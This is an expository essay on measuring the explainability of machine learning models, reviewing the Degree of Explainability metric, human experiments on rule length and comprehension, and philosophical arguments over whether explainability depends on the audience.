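An explanation can also give away the answer. Zhu and Rudzicz produced their written explanations by showing ChatGPT the two sentences and the label, and asking it to complete "The label is … because". Such an explanation may help a reader recover the label simply by rewording it. The labels also came from the data set, so the test measures information about the correct answer and only indirectly about how a black box behaves.

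Zhu and Rudzicz also asked a language model to rate whether each explanation would be easy to understand for a high-school student and, separately, for a university graduate. The measurement therefore includes an audience, but only as the language model represents it. Checking whether the ratings are right would require actual students.

Agentic interpretability, proposed in 2025, involves the receiver even more closely because the AI system builds a model of its user during a conversation and adapts its explanations to her. We therefore cannot change the receiver while holding the explanation fixed. An analyst could still test how well each user predicts the system's behavior before and after the conversation. The result would show how well the system explains itself to those users, but a system that explains itself well to engineers might do badly with loan applicants.

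### The Degree of Explainability

Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, instead try to measure explainability without users. They start from the philosopher Peter Achinstein's view that explaining means answering questions in order to produce understanding. They conclude that a text is more explainable the more questions it can answer about what needs explaining, and call their measure the Degree of Explainability (DoX).

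Their program, DoXpy, calculates it as follows:

1. An analyst lists the aspects that need explaining, such as "heart", "stroke" and "angina".
2. The program splits the text into short clauses, called details, and finds those about each aspect.
3. It combines each aspect with standard question forms such as "what", "why" and "how", which gives questions like "What is angina?"
4. A language model rates from 0 to 1 how well each detail answers each question.
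5. The program removes near-duplicates and ratings below 0.15, adds up the remaining ratings for each question, and averages over all aspects and question forms.

If $A$ is the set of aspects, $Q$ the set of question forms, $D_a$ the details about aspect $a$, and $p(d,q_a)$ the rating of detail $d$ as an answer to question $q_a$, the average DoX is

$$\frac{1}{|Q||A|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{a\in A}\;\sum_{\substack{d\in D_a\\ p(d,q_a)\ge 0.15}} p(d,q_a).$$

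For a list of six aspects of heart disease, a sentence about a journal accepting an article scores 0, while a sentence saying that angina happens when part of the heart does not get enough oxygen scores 0.29. The angina sentence scores highest on questions about causes and effects, and 0 on "who" and "when".

Sovrano and Vitali tested DoX on a credit approval system and a heart disease predictor. Both systems show a prediction and the output of an explanation method. Removing that output lowered the DoX score from 1.52 to 0.46 for the credit system and from 1.49 to 0.53 for the heart system. They acknowledge that this test only compares having an explanation with having none.

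They then used two earlier studies in which participants took a multiple-choice quiz about the subject. Each study compared the basic system with versions that gave users access to more than 50 additional web pages.

| | Credit approval | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 89 |
| Quiz questions | 7 | 18 |
| Questions the basic system could not answer | 5 | 15 |
| DoX of the basic system | 1.19 | 0.21 |
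| DoX with the extra pages | 18.75 | 21.59 |

People with the extra pages did significantly better on the questions that the basic system could not answer. The $p$-value was .007 for credit approval. For heart disease, it was between .0002 and .02 for the three ways of presenting the pages. (The abstract says that the $p$-values were below .01, but the highest was .02.) Sovrano and Vitali conclude that a higher DoX leads to more effective explanations, and describe the measure as "deterministic and entirely objective".

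The studies support a much weaker conclusion. The comparison covers only questions whose answers were missing from the basic system and present in the extra pages, so people using the basic system had to guess or rely on what they already knew. Sovrano and Vitali also took the list of aspects for DoX from the same quizzes. The result shows that DoX can detect whether a text contains the answers to a quiz, and that people do better on the quiz when the text contains them. Each study compared only two levels of DoX, very far apart, so it can't show that smaller differences in the score matter.

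DoX also treats length differently from a two-part score. Each additional relevant, non-duplicate detail adds at least 0.15 to the sum for a question, and DoX subtracts nothing for reading time. In the heart disease study, one version presented the extra material as a document of more than 50 pages. It had the same DoX as the interactive versions because they drew on the same pages. False statements also count, since DoX assumes that the text is true. A page that described the loan policy with "approve" and "refuse" swapped would still contain an answer to every question about it.

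Replacing the trainee with the manager does not change the DoX, so by the test of swapping receivers it is independent of the audience. But the language model acts as a standard reader, and replacing that reader does change the result. Using the Universal Sentence Encoder instead of MiniLM lowers the credit system's score with the extra pages from 18.75 to 12.86. It also changes the order of the question forms. With MiniLM, the heart disease pages score highest on "why" among the eight basic questions, but with the Universal Sentence Encoder "why" ranks sixth. An auditor who wanted to know whether the pages explain causes well would get opposite impressions from the two models, although the extra pages raise the overall score with both.

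People make several other choices before the program runs. Sovrano and Vitali set the threshold of 0.15 by trying it on the two systems they were testing. They also give every question form the same weight, while citing evidence that users of explainable AI care most about "why". They argue that equal weights are probably the only objective solution, because choosing the most relevant question is somewhat subjective. Equal weights avoid favouring any particular user, but they may not match what any user wants to know.

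Sovrano and Vitali accept that two systems with the same DoX can differ in how usable and effective they are. They therefore recommend DoX as a cheaper way to check content during development, but say it cannot fully replace user studies.

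## Whether people understand shorter explanations better

A score that doesn't depend on the reader could still be useful if it predicted how well readers understand explanations. A book's page count, for example, is the same for everyone and predicts how long most adults take to read the book, but we know this only because people have timed adults reading. To find out whether description length predicts understanding, researchers have to vary the length of explanations and test how well people understand them.

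Tests of whether people understand an explanation measure different things. A participant might answer questions quickly, predict the model's outputs accurately, notice when the model is wrong, or feel that the explanation makes sense. Shortening an explanation can improve one of these results without improving the others.

### Learning short and long rules

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested whether people learn a rule more easily when it has a short description. Its measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of times features appear in the shortest formula for the rule that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The lender's two-out-of-three rule has a complexity of five, because it can be written as "high income and (no missed payments or a guarantor), or no missed payments and a guarantor".

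Feldman's 215 participants learned to recognise species of imaginary amoebas, which differed in features such as the shape and number of their nuclei. For each species, a screen showed all the possible amoebas together for 10 to 20 seconds, with members at the top and the others at the bottom. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to pick out the members. Each species was defined by one of 41 kinds of rule, which Feldman divided into six families by number of features and number of members.

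Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variance within each family. Across all the families, complexity and one other factor together explained about half. These results support a weaker claim than Feldman's conclusion that a rule's difficulty is directly proportional to its complexity.

The other factor was which group of amoebas counted as the species. A rule and its opposite have the same Boolean complexity, and therefore the same length, but participants did better when the smaller group was the species.

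One family contains the six kinds of rule that use three yes/no features and accept four of the eight combinations. Psychologists had long studied this family, and earlier experiments had established how hard people find each kind. Feldman wrote that his complexity values predicted the order of difficulty precisely. But he used approximate methods to find his formulas, because finding the shortest one is computationally intractable in general, and two of his formulas can be shortened.

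| Type of rule | Difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Length after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: one feature decides | Easiest | 1 | 1 |
| II: two features match | Second easiest | 4 | 4 |
| III | About the same as IV and V | 6 | 4 |
| IV: the lender's rule | About the same as III and V | 6 | 5 |
| V | About the same as III and IV | 6 | 6 |
| VI: an even number of features | Hardest | 10 | 10 |

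For example, Feldman's type III rule can be written as "neither $a$ nor $c$, or $c$ without $b$", which mentions features four times. With the shorter formulas, types II and III have the same length, although people find type III harder. The easiest rule is still the shortest and the hardest is still the longest, but length no longer matches difficulty exactly.

The match also depends on the choice of language. If "differs from" were a basic operation alongside "and", "or" and "not", the type VI rule would need only three mentions of features, while the lender's rule would need at least four. People find type VI harder than the lender's rule, which is a reason to prefer Feldman's language to this one, but that reason comes from how people learn.

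In *The Logic of Human Learning*, Chater (2000) considered the result important for Boolean concepts, a restricted domain, and asked how far it would generalise. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended the idea to both regular and highly irregular two-dimensional categories. They report that the minimum description length principle gave a good account of how well people learned these categories.

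Feldman's participants had to discover the rule from examples, whereas someone who receives a surrogate as an explanation gets the rule in writing. The amoebas' features were also visible at a glance, but an applicant may not know what a guarantor is. Boolean complexity counts "has a guarantor" as one mention whether or not the applicant understands it.

### How long people take

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people written rules and timed them. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the results of 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions.

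The rules described how an imaginary machine learning system recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One line recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was grumpy and it was raining. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it.

Lage and colleagues varied the number of lines from 2 to 10 and the number of terms in each recommendation from 2 to 5. In other experiments, they varied how often a condition recurred and how many "cognitive chunks" the rules contained. A chunk is a combination of conditions that recurs as a unit, such as "calm or nodding". Each participant in the chunk experiments saw some rules that wrote out every chunk in full each time, and others that defined each chunk at the top and then used its name.

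| Change to the explanation | Extra time, meals | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more chunk | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Names for chunks instead of writing them out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

These times include only correct answers. The effects of chunks and of naming them were statistically significant for both meals and medicines, while the effect of repetition was significant for neither. The effects of extra lines and terms were significant for only one of the two. (The text says this was meals, but the $p$-values point to medicines.)

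Longer explanations generally took more time, but a bit count would not predict how much more. A new chunk added about six times as much time as a new line. An analyst could design a code that assigns six times as many bits to a chunk, but that ratio would come from how long these participants took.

The effect of naming is an especially difficult problem for description length as a measure of explainability. Naming something that recurs is a standard way to shorten a text, and a name cut the lender's tree from 34 bits to 4. But names slowed these participants by 8 to 13 seconds. The names were new to them and they had to look up the definitions, so the experiment doesn't show that names slow down people who already know them.

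Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) used a more familiar subject, credit scoring, in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*. According to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?*, the participants were business students who had never used any of the three formats. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, report that larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though this relationship was weaker in parts of the study.

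The students did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. A table and a tree can represent the same model, so the format of an explanation can matter as well as its content.

Piltaver and colleagues studied trees in more detail. They asked 69 people 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 leaves. The most important factor was how far down the tree someone had to go to answer the question, which they call question depth. This mattered more than the size of the tree.

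In the loan example, the exact tree has 191 questions and takes 36 times as many bits as the five-question tree. But tracing one applicant through it takes at most ten questions, compared with two or three in the smaller tree. Total length therefore overstates the work of looking up one verdict, though it may be a better guide for someone who wants to learn the whole policy.

Speed alone is a poor goal, because leaving out the explanation saves the most reading time. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares explanations of AI advice in a clinical setting, participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with one that combined text and images. They spent about as long on cases with incorrect explanations as on cases with correct ones, so the extra time isn't evidence that they were checking the explanations.

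### Predicting what the model will do

Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length, chunks or repetition on accuracy. They told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so harder explanations may have slowed people down instead of causing mistakes. They also excluded people who could not do the practice questions, who might have made more mistakes with long explanations. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study, reports that accuracy generally fell as explanations got longer, but describes this effect as small compared with the effects on time and satisfaction.

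*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that a shorter explanation can improve prediction. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. For each model, one group saw the weights and the other saw only which features the model used. The fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models' rounded predictions were identical for the ten ordinary apartments in the test. Differences between the groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

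After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new one. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight weights made larger errors than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

This is a good test of description length because both sets of weights were exact explanations, with no residual to complicate the comparison. The shorter one helped people predict the model, and the longer one was worse than no explanation. But the experiment compared only two lengths, and the result may also depend on the features used. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that some of the longer model's weights may have been confusing, such as the negative weight on the total number of rooms.

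Some researchers treat length as a measure of understandability without testing readers each time. In *Measuring Model Understandability by means of Shapley Additive Explanations*, Mariotti, Alonso-Moral and Gatt (2022) propose a metric called SHAP Length. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, and the metric is based on the complexity of the resulting explanation. They justify the metric with game theory and psychological principles, and by showing that it agrees with measures designed for particular kinds of model.

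Simulations from 2026 suggest that a longer explanation could be more helpful. *CoAX* (2026) models how people use explanations and includes simulated experiments on wine data. Without an explanation, the simulated users predicted the AI's output less accurately when they saw more attributes. When an explanation gave each attribute's contribution to the output, they predicted it more accurately with more attributes. Real people may behave differently.

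*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests whether explanations make it easier to predict a language model's answers to questions about a text. Pointing to the most influential sentence in the text helped, but adding the second and third most influential didn't help further. Whole sentences helped more than isolated words, although they are longer.

Reducing an explanation's errors may not help people predict the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted how a model would classify a series of measurements, using heatmaps meant to highlight the parts that mattered. The researchers made some heatmaps less correct by moving the highlights. Differences in correctness did not always change how well people predicted the model. This is only indirect evidence about a surrogate's residual, because a heatmap's correctness differs from a surrogate's fidelity,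 but it gives a reason to test whether people benefit when the residual gets smaller.

### Noticing the model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people could tell when the model was wrong. The model added \$350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. So the explanation that best helped people predict the model did not make them better at correcting it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without weights. Participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's predictions.

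In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own price for each apartment before they saw the model. This time, those who then saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model than those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments the weights had distracted people, and that people who had just predicted the model's inflated price had stayed close to it.

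A fourth experiment tested the first of these explanations, with 800 people and only the two-feature model. Participants did not have to predict the model's output, which removed one possible source of the problem. Those who saw the weights still corrected the model less than those who did not. The difference disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Even a two-feature explanation could therefore distract people from an obvious oddity, and a longer display that included a warning helped them more.

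The loan surrogate could have a similar effect. If the black box approves an applicant it clearly should have refused, and the five-question tree approves him too, someone who knows the tree may find the approval reasonable. Whether this happens depends on the people who use the tree and can't be determined from its length.

### Which explanations people find convincing

In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, people rated explanations with more lines, terms or chunks as harder to use, and their ratings mostly tracked how quickly they worked. Lage and colleagues caution that participants may have preferred quick tasks because finishing sooner raised their rate of pay.

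Fürnkranz and colleagues instead asked people which of two rules seemed more plausible. They used 158 pairs of rules that a computer had learned from data. Each pair contained a shorter and a longer rule that applied to about the same number of cases. In one pair, both rules identified edible mushrooms. The shorter rule used the smell of anise, and the longer one used four properties of the gills, stalk, ring and spores.

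They collected 1,002 judgements from workers on a crowdsourcing platform and calculated the rank correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that people tended to prefer longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Judgements | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
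| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 |
| Films | 160 | −0.01 |

The first two correlations were statistically significant and the last two were not. People did not prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects.

People may have preferred longer rules because they misunderstood "and". A rule with more conditions applies to fewer cases, but some people may read the conditions as a list of separate groups. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with test questions that screened out people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, where the correlation fell to −0.03, but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

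Another reason may be that short and long rules serve different purposes. "It has a trunk" is enough to pick out an elephant, but a list that includes its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears gives a better idea of what an elephant is. The short rule gets a better two-part score because the extra properties don't help identify any more elephants. Someone who wants to know what the members of a group have in common may reasonably prefer the list.

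These judgements do not show that people understood the longer rules better. Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct, and chose topics on which participants could not reliably judge this. Confidence can also have little effect on behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model without them, but they did not follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

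### Experts, laypeople and the typical reader

Most of these experiments tested laypeople, and Lage and colleagues invented aliens to prevent prior knowledge from affecting the results. Studies of people who know the subject suggest that knowledge can change which explanation length works best.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The experts preferred explanations that listed the weight of every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis. In later work by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when accompanied by supporting facts that the rules did not need. These are judgements about plausibility, so they do not show that longer explanations helped the experts predict a model's output.

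Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had the same students judge models on two subjects. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models more comprehensible when the subject was labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller models more comprehensible when it was contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. However, Fürnkranz and colleagues give the number of students as 100, while Piltaver and colleagues give it as 50 and report only that more complex models were less understandable. The reversal would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

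If readers who are familiar with a subject and readers who aren't differ in whether they understand shorter explanations better, no single ranking of explanations by length can be right for both. An analyst could still use length to predict understanding, but would first have to know whether the reader was familiar with the subject.

Research on memory offers one explanation for such differences. Lage and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and that a familiar group can count as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA are nine items to someone who doesn't recognise any groups, but three to someone who knows the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. The second person has less to remember, even though both see the same number of letters.

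Familiarity also varies between features. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg and colleagues (2026) use a questionnaire to measure how understandable each feature is. For "credit score" in a loan decision, the questions cover whether people know what the feature measures, understand its units and can tell whether a value is high or low. In the tree code, every attribute takes the same number of bits to name, so replacing a familiar attribute with an obscure one would not change the length.

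Description length can still be a useful proxy. If a lender tested a sample of applicants and found that they predicted its verdicts better from shorter trees, it could use length to choose between trees for similar applicants without testing every one. The test would have to cover trees of the relevant sizes, since a comparison of two weights with eight is weak evidence about the difference between 34 bits and 40. If the lender wanted to use the two-part score, the test would also have to vary the residual, because varying only the rule's length cannot show how many bits of exceptions justify an extra question.

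Even with a perfect correlation, the lender's measurement would still depend on the reader. The claim that 34 bits is easy to understand would apply only to applicants like those in the sample. A correlation that held for every human being would show that people are alike in this respect, but a computer could still follow the 191-question tree as reliably as the five-question one. The lender would need a new test before using the same scale for loan officers or for a different outcome. It could not learn from how quickly applicants read a tree whether its officers would notice an absurd verdict.

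## The dispute over defining explainability without an audience

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of the loan model and still disagree about whether it is explainable, because they mean different things by the word. *Position* (2026), drawing on a literature survey and a survey of researchers and practitioners, reports that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is. Even explanations that list important features, as LIME's do, have no agreed formal definition.

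Philosophers of science had much the same argument about explanations of nature, decades before anyone tried to explain a neural network.

### Explanations as proofs and as answers

Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument whose premises include a general law and whose conclusion is the event to be explained. His theory of scientific explanation was the dominant one in the mid-twentieth century. If someone asks why a pipe burst overnight, the premises are that water expands when it freezes, that the pipe was full and sealed, and that the temperature fell far below zero.

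In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel accepted that people talk about explaining something *to* somebody, and that an account that satisfies one listener may puzzle another. He wanted a concept of explanation that did not depend on the listener, and pointed to mathematical proof as a precedent. A proof may convince one student and baffle another, but logicians define a valid proof without mentioning students, as one in which each line follows from earlier lines by stated rules.

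The two-part score resembles a proof in this respect. Anyone can check that the five-question tree and its list of exceptions reproduce the lender's 1,024 verdicts, and the result doesn't depend on who checks. The score does depend on a code, just as a proof is valid only under some set of rules.

But a valid argument can fail to explain its conclusion. Given the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun, anyone can deduce the height of the pole, yet the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. Hempel's critics used this example to argue that validity was not enough for explanation. The plain table of the lender's verdicts has the same defect, because it implies every verdict without giving a reason for any.

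In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argued that the context determines which question someone is asking. "Why did the lender refuse her?" may mean "Why her, when it approved her brother?" or "Why refuse, when it could have offered a smaller loan?" The context also determines what kind of answer is relevant. In a story van Fraassen tells, the length of a tower's shadow explains the tower's height, because its builder wanted the shadow to reach a particular terrace.

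Sovrano and Vitali based the Degree of Explainability on Peter Achinstein's view that explaining is something one person does to help another understand. This view gives the listener a larger role than van Fraassen's theory does. If a loan officer and an applicant ask the same question about the same inputs, one answer can be correct for both but may help only one of them understand.

Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, connects understanding with short descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise his view as the claim that we understand a set of observations if we have an explanation that compresses them and would let us reproduce the data or predict more. They add that compression alone can't be enough, since a zip file doesn't usually help anyone understand the original file.

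Wilkenfeld means compression that is useful to a mind, so this supports counting bits less than it seems to. The person who has the compressed form must be able to unpack it. A loan officer can unpack the policy's 4-bit name, but an applicant who has only memorised the name cannot.

### Definitions that name an audience

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) start from the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They point out that the audience determines both which details are suitable and whether the result is clear, so their own definition begins, "Given a certain audience, explainability refers to the details and reasons a model gives".

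*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) calls a system explainable if some explainer can give an addressee information that enables her to understand a particular aspect of the system in a particular context. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) includes in its definition the purpose, the audience and the language of both the model and the explanation. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) adds the listener's prior belief in each fact that an explanation could mention.

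These definitions fit how researchers talk. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) compares the keywords in published definitions of "explanation", "XAI" and "explainability", and finds that "user" and "understand" are frequent in all three. But word counts show only how people use a term, not whether everything researchers measure under that name has to vary with the user.

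Barredo Arrieta and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. A few lines after their definition, they write that it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood something, but that researchers could measure objectively how far they can explain a model's internals. They count any reduction in a model's complexity as a step towards explainability, and say that the size of the reduction corresponds to how explainable the resulting model is. Unlike their definition, this measure doesn't require an audience. The two are compatible only if they concern different things, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do describe understandability as having two sides, the model's and the human's.

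Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish transparency from explainability. They treat transparency as a property of the system, and explainability as a process in which someone uses background knowledge to reason about transparent information and comes to understand it. An object's fall from a table is transparent because an observer can watch the whole event, but how well she understands it depends on how much physics she knows.

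Sokol and Flach use the example of a small decision tree, which is both transparent and explainable if the reader knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. A very large tree shows the same kind of structure, but many readers can't reason about it. Sokol and Flach suggest leaving the reasoning to an algorithm, which could search the tree for a similar case with a different verdict.

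This would work for the lender's 191-question tree. Each exception sits next to a leaf with the opposite verdict, and only one answer separates the two. If the model refuses an applicant as an exception, a program could find that question and tell her which answer would have led to approval. The program doesn't change the tree's length or fidelity. But by Sokol and Flach's definition, the tree could be explainable to someone who has the program but not to someone who has only a printout.

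Sokol and Flach doubt that being able to predict a model's outputs is enough to show understanding. Someone can follow the branches of a decision tree by rote without being able to apply any of it to a new problem, just as a student can pass an exam by memorising the answers. They propose testing understanding with questions, much as teachers do.

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) develops this into six groups of abilities: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Which abilities matter depends on the person. If a company ranks job applicants with an AI system, a rejected applicant needs to understand one output. The hiring manager needs to know how the system uses information about applicants, and a developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code produces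 its decisions.

Simulatability covers only one of the six groups, so on this view even a perfect test of prediction would leave most of understanding unmeasured. Researchers can still test each ability, which answers the complaint that "understanding" is too vague to study. The drawback is that a single reader may have several scores. For example, the applicant who best predicts the loan model's decisions may not know how to change the model.

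A practical argument leads to the same view. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments about medical AI, quotes the observation that an explanation written for readers with a computer science background may help manufacturers and auditors but give a doctor almost no insight. A simple explanation for patients may be just as useless to the doctor. This is a good reason to write several explanations of one model, but it doesn't show that the model's own explainability changes with the reader. Two philosophers of medical AI give the most developed argument that it does.

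### Explanatory pragmatism and the coma model

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define a model as explainable to an audience, by a particular explainer, to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw certain inferences about the model. The relevant inferences are those the audience needs for the purposes that matter in the conversation. Nyrup and Robinson argue that there is no well-defined sense in which one system is more explainable than another without an audience and a purpose.

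The purposes are those of whoever is discussing the explanation. Suppose Mo's fridge breaks and he says that he doesn't understand it but Jill does. He means that Jill can repair it, and he is right if she can, even if she has no interest in fridges. Similarly, a regulator can claim that a model is not explainable to loan applicants because they can't tell whether to appeal, even if none of them wants to. Nyrup and Robinson consider this an advantage because disputes about explainability are often about what people *should* be able to do.

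Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. Researchers developed it at a military hospital in Beijing. The model was 88% accurate on validation data, some of which came from a hospital in another city. Doctors had scored eight of the patients who regained consciousness below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support, and the model predicted recovery for seven of them.

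The model is a linear function of nine features, such as the patient's age and the activity in particular brain areas. Its developers called it interpretable because it was simple, used features that neuroscientists already used and agreed with earlier studies. Nyrup and Robinson examine this claim for three purposes:

- Neuroscientists who want to do further research can easily compare the model's nine features with other studies. The model is highly explainable for this purpose.
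- Doctors who have to decide whether to use it at a hospital with different patients need to know whether the same correlations will hold there. Depression, antidepressants, meditation and childhood poverty can all affect the brain activity that the model relies on, and nobody knows how much this matters. For this purpose, the model is not fully explainable.
- Doctors who want to combine the prediction with other evidence, such as a blood test, need to know whether the two are independent. If the brain activity in question also produced the substance in the blood, a positive test would add little. For this purpose, too, the model is not fully explainable.

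The model's nine weights take the same number of bits in all three cases, so their length can't determine whether the model serves a given purpose. This is strong evidence against using length alone to decide whether a hospital has explained enough.

The example is weaker as evidence about what kind of property explainability is. The doctors at the new hospital can follow the model completely. They lack facts about brains that no explainer could give them, because neuroscientists haven't discovered those facts yet. By Nyrup and Robinson's definition, a discovery about the effects of antidepressants could make the model more explainable without changing the model or the doctors' ability to reason. A defender of the intrinsic view would say that the doctors already have a full explanation of the model and lack only an explanation of the patients.

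Nyrup and Robinson come close to accepting this description. They say their definition identifies the information an audience needs but does not imply that giving this information would count as an explanation *of* the system.

They also list five things that can make a system hard to explain: complexity (which they call an intrinsic feature of the model), secrecy, a lack of technical literacy, features that don't match any concept the audience has, and missing knowledge of the subject. A traffic example separates the last two from complexity. A model predicts congestion at a junction from a simple rule about activity in a group of pixels in camera images. The rule makes sense if the pixels show a main road leading to the junction. But if they show a car park on the other side of the city, nobody can see why the rule works, even though it is just as simple and the pixels are just as easy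 to identify. Both rules could have the same length when written in a code for pixels.

A common objection to views of this kind is that they allow bad explanations. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised it against van Fraassen in 1987, and Nyrup and Robinson adapt it to their own case. Suppose the coma model predicts that a patient won't recover, and the only purpose of explaining this to his relatives is to help them tell a coherent story about his illness. If they believe in astrology, an account of the stars' positions may do this very well.

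Nyrup and Robinson accept that this would be a good explanation in that context. But they reply that such contexts are rare, because people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and the stars have no influence on the model or the patient. Giving relatives only a comforting story would also usually be paternalistic, and they think this ethical objection is better than arguing about the word "explanation".

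The reply is reasonable, but it relies on whether the model uses the position of the stars, which depends only on the model and not on the relatives. If truth is one of the purposes of an explanation, someone has to check the explanation against the system, and the result is the same whether the audience believes in astrology or doubts it.

### Explainability as a property of the model

The opposite view has defenders too, though they have worked it out in less detail. An exchange in an online forum began by comparing a credit model to a physicist. The physicist processes hundreds of petabytes of data and concludes that the Higgs boson exists, while the model processes terabytes about a customer called Steve and calculates that the bank should lend him at most \$14,200. If a layperson asks for the reasons behind either result, a short answer explains almost nothing, and they can't follow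 a complete one. The writer concluded that the model was no less explainable than the physicist.

One commenter tested the comparison by reading the Wikipedia article on the Higgs boson, and decided after 90 seconds that they lacked the knowledge for even a basic grasp of it. They still thought that a subject that takes years of study differs in degree from a calculation with 33 million terms.

The commenter's distinction is useful. Years of study add to what a reader already knows, which can make a later explanation short. A physicist can describe the boson to a colleague in a few pages by giving its mass, charge, spin and decays. But if the 33 million terms follow no pattern, no amount of study will shorten the list. The post is right that a layperson can't follow either answer, but some people can understand an explanation of the boson, and there may be nobody who can understand one of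 the loan.

Another commenter proposed taking people out of the definition and calling a model explainable if it builds compact theories of the world. A model that had discovered general relativity would be explainable, but one that had memorised that a stone falls from a height of exactly 5, 5.37 or 7.8 metres would not. The commenter accepted that some theories may be too complex for any human to understand even in their shortest form, but still wanted to call explainability an intrinsic property.

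The equations of general relativity are short, but most people can't use them. By this definition, then, a model could be highly explainable and still baffle almost everyone who asked about it. Applying the definition also requires looking at more than the model's ordinary outputs. If stones only ever fell from those three heights, "it falls" would be a perfect surrogate for both models, and a score based on the inputs that actually occur would be the same for both. Distinguishing the models would require trying other heights or looking inside them.

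The same commenter then suggested, as an alternative, that explainability might be the quality of a model's lossy compression, which discards some of the detail. Lossy audio formats discard sounds that people can't hear, so their designers have to know about human hearing. Explainability would likewise depend on human abilities, and researchers could measure it by how closely people reconstruct the real theory from summaries of different lengths.

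How much a person can reconstruct from a summary depends on what that person knows, even though the summary's length is the same for everyone, so the alternative is a measure that is relative to the audience. The commenter had switched camps within a few sentences, without changing their mind about how models or people work.

### Explanations to discover inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a better reason to think that explanations exist without an audience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour, in the steps by which it computes each output. They call the idealised form of this explanation an "ur-explanation" and think the researcher's job is to uncover it. They want the entities in this explanation to be real parts of the network rather than convenient fictions.

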